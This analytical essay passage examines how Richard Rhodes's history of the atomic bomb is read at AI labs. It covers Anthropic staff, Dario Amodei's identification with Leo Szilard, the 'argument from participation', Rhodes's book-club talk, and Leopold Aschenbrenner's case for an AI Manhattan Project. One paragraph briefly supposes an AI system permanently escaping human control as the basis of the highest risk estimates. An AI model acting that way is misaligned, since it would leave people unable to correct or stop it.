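None of this proves what the staff felt when Roose visited. His article and the ones that followed it describe 2023, and Coxon, who joined in 2026, can't confirm what they report. Hubinger was there in both years, so he is the more useful witness. His case suggests that the fear was real, at least among the people working on alignment, and that it outlasted the publicity of the summer of 2023.

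### "Holy text" and "AI Doomsday Bible"

After the report that the book was popular among Anthropic's employees, other journalists made stronger claims about it. Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic in July 2023 that Rhodes's history was a kind of holy text for a certain type of AI researcher. WIRED then called it the "AI Doomsday Bible".

Warzel's own reporting added mainly an interview with Rhodes, who has never worked at an AI lab and had learned of his following there only in May, when Patel told him. Warzel himself called Rhodes's book a "holy text," but only for researchers who believe that their creations might kill us all. Because he applied the phrase only to frightened researchers, their fear is not evidence of how the book affected them.

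WIRED's label went further, and it was again a magazine's phrase for researchers' reading habits. Anyone can check whether a book is popular by asking around the office, but it is much harder to check whether people treat it as a bible, which would mean looking to it for instruction and deferring to what they find. Of the three outlets' reporters, only the one from the New York Times had spent weeks inside a lab, and he made the most modest claim.

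The larger claim may still be true. Patel's interview came out on 23 May, about seven weeks before Roose's article, so the book's reputation among AI researchers did not begin with the press. Patel was relaying what people in the field had told him. He also mentioned a good friend at one of the AI companies, but didn't say the friend admired the book. In August, Boaz Barak began his notes on Windows on Theory by saying he had "heard great things" about it. People in and around AI were clearly recommending the book to each other that summer. Some of these readers worked at labs and others wrote or taught, but the phrase "AI researchers" covers most of them.

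The film *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July. It gave editors a reason to want articles about AI and the bomb, and it gave everyone a convenient comparison, including people who had not read Rhodes's 886-page book. Roose's visit came before the release, but the trailer was already out when Patel interviewed Rhodes in the spring. Nobody can now separate the film's influence on that summer's comparisons from the book's.

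### Young scientists on a mission

WIRED also offered a less gloomy explanation for the book's appeal. Rhodes shows young scientists working together on something that matters to the whole world, and young people in AI may like to see themselves that way.

Rhodes told Patel that the average age at Los Alamos was 27, and that Oppenheimer, at 39, was "an old guy". Oppenheimer had to recruit physicists without telling them what they would be building. He would take a candidate for a walk, away from any hidden microphones, and promise him that the work would certainly end this war and might end all war. This persuaded most of them. Vox described Hubinger's audience at Anthropic as engineers in their twenties and thirties, and they too had been told that their work might decide how things turned out for everyone.

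Patel himself read the book this way. He spoke of an eclectic group of people in AI who know that they are part of something historic. His friend at the AI company was in great demand because he could get the most efficiency out of the specialised chips used to train models. He reminded Patel of the chemists and metallurgists whom the Manhattan Project needed for one obscure step in separating isotopes. The comparison conveys no fear, only the pleasure of having a rare skill when something historic requires it.

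The same book can inspire both dread and a sense of importance, because both depend on the technology being as powerful as its makers think. If AI turned out to be an ordinary product, a worried engineer could relax, but he would also have to give up the idea that he was living through his generation's Los Alamos. This gives him some reason to hold on to the fear, but it doesn't make the fear mistaken, since the bomb was as powerful as the physicists thought.

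Most of the scientists Rhodes interviewed no longer felt dread about their work. When Patel asked how many regretted it, Rhodes answered that "they really didn't think that way anymore". They did regret how governments had used the work, and most had since tried to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons. These were old men talking decades later, and people who have lived with a decision for that long usually find a way to justify it. Still, a reader who believes the bomb scientists looked back on their work with dread is relying more on a few famous remarks by Oppenheimer than on what most of his colleagues told Rhodes.

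During the war, dread led few people to stop working on the bomb. In Rhodes's account, scientists at Los Alamos had begun to think they might be doing something horrendous when Niels Bohr arrived and argued that the bomb was so terrible that it might make large wars impossible. Oppenheimer took up the idea, which helped the staff go on building the weapon even though it appalled them. Rhodes believes Bohr was largely right. He points out that deaths from war peaked at about 15 million in 1943 and have since stayed at one or two million a year, though he concedes that this peace depends on a permanent threat of destruction.

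The history only half supports the lesson of dread. The bomb's builders had good reason to be afraid, but fear didn't stop them from finishing it, and a sense of mission helped them bear the fear. Amodei described a modern version of that mission to Roose, arguing that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Haydn Belfield had read the same book a year earlier and worried about this kind of reasoning, because the fear that someone worse would build the bomb had drawn Szilard's generation into a race when no one else was racing.

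Roose ended his visit reassured. He thought the previous generation of technology founders might have done less harm if they had worried as much as Anthropic did. By August 2026, The Information was calling the staff's belief that they were important actors in history a big part of the company's technological and commercial success. That is a journalist's judgement, but it fits Oppenheimer's experience on his recruiting walks, where the promise of ending all war persuaded most of the physicists he asked to join.

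## Dario Amodei and Leo Szilard

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also admires Rhodes's history. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a film that Bloomberg released on 10 June, the journalist Emily Chang asked him whether it was one of his favourite books, and he said it was. When she asked if he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, he answered, "The figure I most identified with was Leo Szilard."

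Amodei described Szilard only as the person who first thought of a chain reaction, then explained what he disliked about Oppenheimer as a model. To some extent, he saw Oppenheimer as "a failure case". He said in *Inside Anthropic* that people would not get through this period by relying on "larger-than-life personalities" or on anyone who wants to be in the middle of everything. Many powerful actors have an interest in AI, and he thought it could end well for everyone only with "checks and balances everywhere".

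The answer lasts about half a minute. Bloomberg released a 70-minute version a week later, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In it, he is discussing the odds of civilisational collapse forty seconds after the same question, so the editors can't have cut much from the answer. The Information wrote in August that Amodei identifies with Szilard, but it gave no source and was probably repeating this interview.

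Amodei made the comparison explicitly and drew a lesson from it, which makes the interview better evidence than most of what reporters have collected at Anthropic. But the company was already five years old by then, and he didn't say when he had read the book, so the interview can't show that Szilard's example had anything to do with founding it.

One much older episode does resemble Szilard's conduct. On 10 March 2003, ten days before the United States invaded Iraq, Amodei, then a 20-year-old student at the California Institute of Technology, read a student petition against the war to Pasadena City Council. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal profile, quotes him as speaking for people who create technology and were "profoundly distressed that it be used indiscriminately for war". Szilard's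 signers made the same claim in 1945, that they deserved a say in how the bomb was used because they had helped make it. As a second-year student, Amodei had a weaker basis for the claim, and nothing suggests that he had Szilard in mind.

### What each man could do

Amodei's position has features of both Szilard's and Oppenheimer's. Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb, pressed the government to build it and then tried to restrain its use, but had little power throughout. Oppenheimer joined the project later and directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

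Amodei most resembles Szilard in his foresight. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and at OpenAI he helped develop scaling laws. He recalls that few people then expected larger scale to make models smarter. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. But Szilard gave his patent to the Admiralty to keep the idea quiet, whereas Amodei acted on his prediction by leading the OpenAI teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT.

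Amodei is less like the Szilard who drafted the letter to Roosevelt. Szilard needed a government because nobody else could pay for a bomb. Amodei raised his money privately and mostly asks government for restrictions. He wants controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Since Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, he has also wanted compulsory testing before release. Szilard sought support for atomic research in 1939 and limits on the bomb's use in 1945, while Amodei is building AI and seeking limits on it at the same time.

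Amodei told Chang that this arrangement was "dangerous and unstable" and that he would not have chosen it. He argued that every earlier powerful technology was built by government or began there, citing nuclear weapons, the internet, GPS and mobile phones. That is too sweeping, since railways, electric power and the aeroplane owed a great deal to private inventors and firms. Even the bomb, one of his own examples, began as an idea of Szilard, a refugee who had trouble getting any government to take his patent.

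Amodei's daily work is much more like Oppenheimer's. He runs the laboratory that builds the technology, and he estimates that he spends half his time talking to a fast-growing staff about the company's culture. According to Freedom Bunker, he holds all-staff sessions called "Dario Vision Quests", and employees receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that its list of risk factors included both the end of humanity and Amodei's reputation. A company that depends so much on one man's reputation has at least part of the problem he sees in Oppenheimer. However, Fortune also reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold almost equal stakes, and all seven were still at the company in June.

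Amodei also has powers that neither physicist had, including the power to restrict the use of what his company builds. Szilard spent July 1945 trying to get a hearing for a restriction on the bomb's use. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could use it for defence before attackers had anything similar. Chang asked why anyone should be comfortable with a company choosing who gets access. Amodei replied that the choice was based on a specific fear about cybersecurity and that Anthropic might not choose perfectly. He added that holding the model back had hurt the company "enormously" in commercial terms.

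Neither physicist had an ownership stake in the bomb, either. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and by the end of the first week Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each had a stake worth more than $21 billion. Both have pledged 80 per cent of their founding equity to charity. Amodei seems aware of how odd his position is. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported his unease that so much power had gathered in the AI industry "overnight" and by accident.

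### Oppenheimer as a failure case

Amodei did not explain what he thinks Oppenheimer failed at. Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography behind the 2023 film, told the Union of Concerned Scientists that Oppenheimer directed the project and began warning of the weapon's dangers immediately afterwards. If Oppenheimer's failure was warning too late, Amodei has avoided it, because he has issued warnings for years while also releasing products.

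Amodei's own words suggest that he meant instead the danger of having one person at the centre of everything. The history supports this reading less well. Oppenheimer was central to the laboratory, but Groves and the President made the decisions, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's clearance. He was subject to plenty of checks, while the people above him were subject to hardly any. Szilard's case shows this better, since Groves could hold his petition until it no longer mattered. The lesson about checks and balances therefore comes more from Szilard's defeat than from anything he achieved.

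Szilard was an outsider, though not by choice. Roosevelt died before the two could meet, and Truman's office sent Szilard on to Byrnes, who received him in May 1945 and dismissed his arguments. His biographer William Lanouette, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette’s Interview*, attributes his obscurity to the range of his work and to his being too far ahead of his time. The science writer Mark Wolverton, recommending books on Five Books, calls him "a gadfly" who annoyed people but made them think. Amodei is in charge at Anthropic, so his position is less like Szilard's than that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning.

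Critics tend to compare Amodei to Oppenheimer instead. The essay on the a16z website imagines a private company called McBombalds that owns the atomic bomb and has Oppenheimer among its executives. The company will stage a demonstration for Japanese observers and supply the government with a bomb that disarms itself over populated areas, while keeping an arsenal without that restriction for itself. This is an investor's satire and not a fair account of Anthropic, but the joke depends on a real difference between Anthropic and the signers of the Franck Report, who asked for a demonstration but had no bombs of their own.

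### The argument from participation

Three years before he named Szilard, Amodei had publicly explained why he was building AI. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose in 2023 that if a developer believes language models carry existential risk, "the only responsible thing to do" is to stop building more advanced ones. When Roose put such criticisms to Amodei, he replied that if everyone of good conscience followed a rule of staying out of AI, the only people left would be those who ignored the rule and thought, "I'm just going to do whatever I want."

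This is the argument from participation, applied to AI. It works only if the technology is coming anyway, a careful builder would change how it turns out, and that builder stays careful while competing with the others.

The thought experiment takes the technology's arrival for granted. It also removes every conscientious person from the field, although Amodei was deciding only for himself and his colleagues. If Anthropic alone had stayed out, other conscientious people would have remained. Amodei says so himself. When Chang doubted that AI's leaders could trust each other, he offered the example of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom he said he has known for 15 years. So the case for Anthropic has to be that one more careful builder helps, which is a much weaker claim than that only reckless people would otherwise build AI.

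By 2026 Amodei had a better version of his argument. He told Chang that the danger comes from a "very straightforward recipe", from the existence of many countries and companies, and from new companies that appear "if the void isn't filled". This argument doesn't assume that his rivals are wicked, but it doesn't address the risk that someone who joins a race to make it safer may also make it faster. Belfield estimates that the scientists' fear of Germany may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. Amodei partly accepts that joining adds risk. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* he put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 per cent and argued that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it, which concedes that the company raises it somewhat.

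Amodei gave Roose two further reasons to think that a careful builder changes the outcome. The first was that researchers need advanced models to study the dangers of advanced models. Roose's comparison was that nobody learns to avoid crashes in Formula 1 by practising in a Subaru. The second was that a company that never released anything might solve every safety problem, but the public would still be using somebody else's less safe product.

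The other reason was technical. Amodei said that the danger and its solution are often "coupled with each other", so the same advance can contribute to both. His example was Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers give a model written principles and a second model checks how well the first follows them. Teaching a model to understand language well makes it more capable and also lets it recognise when it is breaking a principle.

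Roose found both reasons more convincing than the appeal to conscience. Both are good reasons for doing safety research on the best models, but they don't obviously require a company to compete for the lead. Anthropic's founders at first considered studying other companies' models, but decided they needed powerful models of their own. That meant raising hundreds of millions of dollars for processors, and after that they needed customers.

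In the Bloomberg film Amodei compared Anthropic to a new airline that is ten times safer than the others but can't promise never to crash. The comparison leaves out how a new airline affects the total number of crashes. If five airlines of equal size each had one crash a year, making one of them ten times safer would cut the yearly total from 5 to 4.1. Adding a sixth airline that is ten times safer, while the others fly as much as before, would raise the total to 5.1. The newcomer reduces crashes only if it takes passengers from the others or gets them to improve. An AI disaster could also harm people who aren't customers of any AI company.

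Amodei answers that Anthropic does get the others to improve, through what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals sometimes copy good work because they admire it, as he says Google did when it took up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Others follow because they would look bad if they didn't. He thinks that if a majority of the industry behaves well, the untrustworthy minority will have little choice but to do the same. Ben Mann had similarly told Roose in 2023 that he wanted companies to compete over whose model was safest.

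Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic. A rival that copies its safety research can also copy its products. The bomb's history is not very encouraging, because the Manhattan Project's main effect on other governments was to prove that a bomb would work.

Liang also worried about commercial pressure, which he expected to push Anthropic towards releasing bigger and more dangerous models. Roose thought the moral argument sounded too much like the claim that only a good guy with a chatbot can stop a bad guy with one. He also pointed out that it assumes Anthropic's motives will stay pure even if safety starts to hurt its competitive position. The company's origin supports his point, since OpenAI had also promised to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's founders left it partly because they thought it had drifted from its mission.

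Amodei replied in 2026 that he had been "paranoid at every scale of the company" about losing either its values or its will to win. He says he chose to sell mainly to businesses because consumer products reward addiction, and a business model that conflicts with a company's values will eventually override them. He also says that cutting off access to Claude in China cost several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of revenue. If the figure is right, this was a serious sacrifice, and so was withholding Mythos.

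Amodei told Chang that Anthropic could be so careful with Mythos because it was in the lead. He said it had earlier delayed the first Claude by a few months, when in an ideal world it might have spent years studying what could go wrong. If caution depends on being ahead, a careful company must first get ahead, which requires many of the things Liang was worried about. Quartz made a related complaint that Amodei, whose January essay describes the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap, was helping to lead the gold rush he described.

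Szilard's career is a fair test of the argument, because fear of a German bomb had led him to believe it. Rotblat had left the project, but Szilard stayed in Chicago after Germany was beaten and tried to change the outcome from inside. He failed because he had no authority over the result. Amodei can fairly say that he has such authority, but then the argument works only for someone with Oppenheimer's job or a bigger one, the sort of central figure Amodei says should not exist.

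Amodei's answer to this problem is checks and balances, since a powerful builder is less alarming if other people can overrule him. He told Chang that he was scared of both companies and government having the technology, and he asked for compulsory testing and auditing of models. He also said that people who know nothing about him would be "pretty rational" to start from distrust. That position is sensible for someone who identifies with Szilard, and it means that the argument from participation can't rest on the builder's good character alone, which was all the 2023 thought experiment offered.

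### Inevitability in the two essays of 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the essay, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and wants to start on a battle plan against the risks. The metaphor of adolescence implies that this stage is unavoidable, though it can go well or badly.

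The essay supports this with a trend. Amodei sees "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI’s cognitive capabilities" behind the public's swings between boredom and excitement. He thought AI systems might be only one or two years from building the next generation by themselves. Lockwood, who published notes on the essay, doubted that the increase was smooth. He compared it to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thinks people have preserved that rule by reinterpreting it.

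A more basic difficulty is that a scaling law is conditional. It predicts how much improvement to expect if someone pays for more data and computing power, but not whether anyone will pay. Germany had the physics of fission in 1939 but never built the factories needed to make a bomb. Amodei has watched people keep paying for so long that he may find it hard to separate the two questions. He told Chang that he had followed a graph and concluded that Anthropic would probably become the AI company with the highest revenue and valuation at around this time. He was right, but many people at Anthropic were working to bring that about.

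In June he still opposed stopping, saying in the longer Bloomberg interview, "I'm not someone who believes we should shut this technology down." According to a profile that accompanies a transcript of *Inside Anthropic*, he doesn't believe a global pause is possible and has compared the AI race to nuclear arms competition. But that comparison can also be used to argue that a pause is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other far more than AI companies do, yet they agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 and to limit some of their missiles in 1972.

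An essay Amodei published the same month shows his position starting to change. He wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" within a few months, and Mythos was his main example. He said earlier measures were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". So his view of what could be done had depended partly on politics and could change with the evidence.

In January Amodei estimated that AI systems would begin improving AI systems in a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. In a television interview that weekend, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said more bluntly, "We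 need to slow down."

This partly revises the earlier view. Amodei still expects powerful AI to arrive and still means to build it, but he has given up the idea that nobody can affect when it arrives. The argument from participation depended heavily on that idea. If the labs can agree to slow down, people of good conscience have something to do besides building. This is consistent with Rhodes's view of the bomb, since something can be close to inevitable and still come later. Amodei could reasonably answer that other companies listen to him about pace only because Anthropic is at the front, and that Liang, who builds no frontier models, could not have got the same attention by asking them to stop.

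A voluntary slowdown among competing laboratories resembles the publication embargo that Szilard attempted in early 1939 and Joliot ended, although Amodei isn't known to have made that comparison himself. In one way, a single holdout threatens Amodei's version less. Joliot's neutron count was available to everyone once he published it, whereas a lab that refuses to slow down doesn't immediately hand its results to the others. It does gain a lead on them, though, which companies find harder to tolerate than physicists did. Joliot would have lost some credit for a discovery by waiting, while Anthropic could lose its customers and, since November, its shareholders' money by slowing down.

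## Richard Rhodes's visit to Anthropic's book club

Late in 2025 Richard Rhodes and his wife travelled to San Francisco, where he spoke to Anthropic's employee book club, which had ordered 100 copies of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. This is the best-documented case of people at a frontier lab reading the book together, but the only source is an article published in August 2026 by Cory Weinberg of The Information, who heard the story from Rhodes while visiting him at home in West Seattle. Neither Anthropic nor any member of the club seems to have described the visit in public. Still, Rhodes is 89 and has a Pulitzer Prize, so he has little reason to invent a talk that the people who attended could deny.

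Rhodes told Weinberg that he had never met Dario Amodei, so the book's best-known admirer at the company probably wasn't in the room.

### A hundred copies

Weinberg calls the book "essential reading" for Anthropic's employees, but an order of 100 copies suggests a narrower readership. In mid-2023, when the company had 160 employees, that would have been enough for well over half of them. Weinberg gives no headcount for late 2025, but Anthropic had probably passed 2,000 employees by then, which would mean about one copy for every twenty. The share would be just under 7 per cent at 1,500 employees and just over 3 per cent at 3,000.

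The number of copies is only a rough guide to the number of readers. Some employees probably owned the book already, and others probably took a copy but gave up during the early physics. It would also help to know who the readers were, because senior researchers who read it could influence the company more than the same number of readers in sales.

Even so, few companies could interest one employee in twenty in such a long history book. The book's admirers at Anthropic may well consider it "essential", but the order doesn't show that most of their colleagues have opened it. An older version of the claim fits better. In July 2023 Meghan McCarty Carino interviewed the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews for the radio programme Marketplace. According to the programme note, he had reported that histories of the Manhattan Project had become "required reading among some researchers".

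### Coal, cars and moral panic

Only a summary of the talk is public. Weinberg writes that Rhodes gave the club a view that seems to conflict with the staff's belief that they are building a "once-in-a-civilization" technology. Rhodes gave Weinberg a fuller version at home months later.

Rhodes said he had watched the rise of AI with a sense of déjà vu. He was struck first by "the moral panic side", the general feeling that a new technology will destroy the world, which he said had come up every time. When people in seventeenth-century Britain took to burning coal, preachers called it the devil's excrement. People also protested against the car. He said every technology has a dark side and a bright side, and "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until it becomes a human artefact like any other.

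Rhodes argues that every new technology causes alarm, so alarm is weak evidence of danger, and that controls arrive in the end. Many people at Anthropic would reject the first claim. Weinberg contrasts it with Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" for civilisation, the top of the range Amodei gave Bloomberg in June. Amodei took the danger seriously well before Anthropic existed. According to Weinberg, he wrote early memos at OpenAI on computers with no internet connection, so that nobody could hack them remotely, and he worried about being kidnapped in China.

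The second claim is easier for them to accept. Amodei has asked for compulsory testing and an agreed pace of development, which are the kind of controls Rhodes has in mind. Amodei would probably object to the word "slowly". Weinberg doesn't report whether anyone in the club argued with Rhodes about it.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot takes the first claim further than Rhodes does, arguing that predictions of AI doom repeat much older stories about the end of the world. He concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a fear can come from an old story and still be correct. In 1932 Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel in which men throw atomic bombs from biplanes by hand, and a year later he conceived the chain reaction. When the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Rhodes in 2023 whether Szilard would have done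 so without the novel, Rhodes found it very hard to say.

Szilard was one of many people who expected terrible weapons. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how common it once was to predict that new weapons would end civilisation. The prediction appeared even in books on other subjects, such as T. A. Rickard's 1932 history of metals. According to the article, these writers reasoned correctly that each future war would bring more destructive weapons. Thirteen years after Rickard's book, one bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The writers were wrong that civilisation would end, but anyone who had dismissed their warnings as a moral panic would have been badly prepared for 1945.

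Any list of false alarms about the end of the world is also biased, because nobody would be left to add a true one. Past panics are good evidence against predictions of lesser disasters, since survivors could record whether those happened, but weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, which is part of what worries people at Anthropic.

### Harms that leave time to learn

Coal smoke bothered Londoners long before Rhodes's preachers, and Edward I tried to ban the fuel in 1306. The London smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later. Cars also killed many people before they were regulated, but the delay was shorter. In 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, Congress passed the first major federal law on vehicle safety, 58 years after Ford began selling the Model T.

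These harms were recoverable only in a limited sense, since the people who died could not be brought back. But after each smog or crash, society could still count its losses and change the rules. Parliament and Congress acted partly because people were frightened and angry, so Rhodes's panics and his controls are less separate than he makes them sound.

Coal supports Rhodes's argument less well than cars do. The preachers objected to the smoke and the smell but knew nothing about carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries. Some of the damage it does to the climate can't be undone in the lifetimes of the people living through it, and controls on emissions are still incomplete.

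The bomb is an even harder case, because controls adopted after a war like the one Rhodes described to Patel would come too late for most of the people they were meant to protect. In that simulated war, India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. About 20 million people die at once. Smoke from the fires then dims the sun around the world, crops fail, and up to two billion more people starve over the next several years. In a Salon (2026) interview with John Mecklin, the retiring editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the interviewer remarked that there had been plagues before, but that people had not controlled destructive power on the scale of nuclear weapons until the Manhattan Project.

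It also took a long time for anyone to notice the danger of nuclear winter. Rhodes told Walker that the scientists who first proposed it had been studying dust storms on Mars, where the surface cools when dust blocks the sunlight. They published in 1983, and for the 38 years before that no government could have designed a control with nuclear winter in mind. The US military had a reason not to look closely at fire. Rhodes says its planners counted only blast damage, even though nuclear weapons kill mostly by fire, because a lower estimate of what each bomb could destroy justified more bombs and a larger budget.

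AI could do both kinds of harm. Weinberg conceded that Anthropic's staff might be right, and mentioned recent cyberattacks by AI agents. Those attacks fit Rhodes's argument fairly well, since people noticed them, could investigate them and can now write rules to prevent a repeat. A system that permanently escaped human control would leave no such opportunity, and the highest estimates of risk are based on that possibility.

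*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, with disruptions spreading through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways, and that the usual comparison with sudden nuclear war is misleading. If that is right, there may be more time to respond than the usual comparison implies, but it will be harder to tell what is causing the damage. Coal's effect on the climate is a closer precedent for this kind of damage than anything the preachers complained about.

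### Whether the bomb's controls came in time

The first controls on the bomb came after its first use. Szilard's petition and the Franck Report were attempts to get them earlier, and both failed. In 1946 a government committee that included Oppenheimer proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. Governments never adopted the proposal, but Rhodes told Patel that nobody has since found a better way of thinking about eliminating nuclear weapons.

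The controls that were adopted were weaker, and they developed as the arsenals grew. Truman helped establish that only the President could order a nuclear attack, and only in the most dire circumstances, but Lauder notes that Truman also started the great expansion in the number and power of the weapons. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the first test-ban treaty came in 1963, the year after the two governments came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

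By the 1980s there were about 70,000 nuclear weapons, though each side needed only a few to destroy the other. Rhodes gave Walker several reasons. Neither government knew how many were enough. Soviet factories were supposed to produce 120 per cent of their annual target, and they applied this rule to warheads too. The US Air Force saw that controlling the list of targets would let it justify more bombs, and then more bombers to carry them. By the early 1950s it had 47 per cent of the defence budget.

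Rhodes's story of the 1986 Reykjavik summit shows how much depended on individuals. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's one condition was that Reagan test his planned missile shield only in the laboratory, not in space. Reagan's Secretary of State told him to take the offer, but his adviser Richard Perle warned that Congress would then stop paying for the shield. Reagan refused, even though no one yet knew how to build the shield.

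The record since then is more favourable to Rhodes. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles, and the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki. Rhodes could fairly say that controls can follow a technology as long as they come before a catastrophe, as the controls on the bomb have so far.

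He doesn't think they have made the bomb safe, though. Patel asked him for the odds that someone would set off a nuclear weapon in anger in the next fifty years. Rhodes wouldn't commit to a number but said they were "probably higher than 10%", which is about 0.2 per cent a year, and that this was high enough with millions of lives at stake. He added that every machine malfunctions sooner or later. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Amodei's 25 per cent, because one nuclear explosion would be a much smaller disaster than the collapse of civilisation. But Rhodes was describing a technology that had been under controls for nearly eight decades, and controls can weaken. Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, discuss AI's effect on nuclear weapons as the global system for stopping their spread breaks down.

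### What Rhodes said in 2023

Rhodes sounded more worried about AI when he spoke to Patel in 2023 than he did in Weinberg's article. He said there wasn't much question that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that it was frightening a lot of people while others were ignoring it. He thought there should certainly be laws on AI, as there had been on nuclear weapons with "some success", but he added that people had no idea what was coming.

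That is hard to reconcile with déjà vu, because if AI is following the same course as coal and the car, people have a fair idea of what is coming. But his opinion of what to do has hardly changed. At the end of the 2023 interview he already said that the telephone and television had good outcomes and a dark side, and that people would have to learn to handle dark sides better. So Rhodes seems to have changed his emphasis more than his opinion. When he called the technology transformative, he had known about his AI readers for less than two hours and was answering an interviewer who saw the parallels everywhere. By 2026 he had discussed those readers with Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic and met a roomful of them at Anthropic. He was also writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world and only children are left, and he told Weinberg that "the robots are so stupid and the children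 are so bright."

Another exchange with Patel shows the weakness of reasoning from past experience. A biologist had once told Rhodes that nature had already tried the worst combinations over millions of years, so a laboratory was very unlikely to produce a worse germ. Rhodes found this so comforting that he slept well that night. Patel replied that programs that predict protein shapes might let someone test billions of variants and find a smallpox that binds far better to human cells. The biologist's argument depended on people being slow to search for worse germs, and AI may remove that limit.

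### Where the author and his readers part

Rhodes's belief that the bomb was "essentially inevitable" seems to support the argument from participation only in part, because he reasons from politics as well as physics. Within a week of the news of fission reaching Berkeley, Oppenheimer had a bad drawing of a bomb on his blackboard. British calculations then suggested that a plant to separate the uranium would cost no more than a battleship. Whoever got the first bomb might be able to stop everyone else from building one, so no capable government could safely ignore it. Rhodes told Patel that most countries that later built bombs did so because they feared another country's. Others, including West Germany and South Korea, accepted an ally's protection instead. On this account, someone was almost certain to build the bomb, but governments could still affect how far it spread.

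He also thinks people can reverse the result. Nuclear weapons are only machines, he told Patel, and "We can take them apart." The uranium could go back in the ground. Rhodes doesn't treat inevitability as a reason to build first, though a reader might.

Rhodes is wary of the Manhattan Project as a model for anything else. When Patel asked about people who call for "a Manhattan Project for X", Rhodes answered that the bomb was a very special problem. The basic science was already known, the government ran the work, and anyone who gave away the secret would go to jail. "Nobody was starting a startup with some investment" to build the bomb, he said. Anthropic began in nearly that way, as a startup with private investment.

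Readers can use the book to argue against the lesson Rhodes draws from it. Aktuálně.cz called it a warning for the age of AI in the headline of its review of the Czech translation. The reviewer recalls the gallows humour of scientists who offered to take bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Society could not have learned to manage that risk gradually, as it might with other technologies, because the physicists had to be right before they ran the test.

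## Leopold Aschenbrenner's reading: secrecy and a government project

Rhodes doubts that the Manhattan Project is a good model for anything except building an atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, read Rhodes's book and concluded that the United States would need a second Manhattan Project, this time for AI. He made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024), where he predicts AGI by 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by the end of the decade. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter argues that the AGI forecast depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

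Most of what is known about Rhodes's readers at AI labs comes from journalists, but Aschenbrenner cites the book himself, with page numbers, and draws policy recommendations from it. He had left OpenAI about two months earlier, so he was writing as a former insider, not on the company's behalf.

On his podcast, Patel introduced Aschenbrenner, whom he calls a friend, as a German-raised valedictorian who graduated from Columbia University at 19. At OpenAI, Aschenbrenner joined the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. By June 2024 he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI, with money from Patrick and John Collison and other technology investors. This gave him a financial interest in the future he described, though he probably started the firm because he already expected that future.

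### The memo and the dismissal

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems that hold the models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The company also didn't inform the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and saw no threat to national security. Aschenbrenner later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

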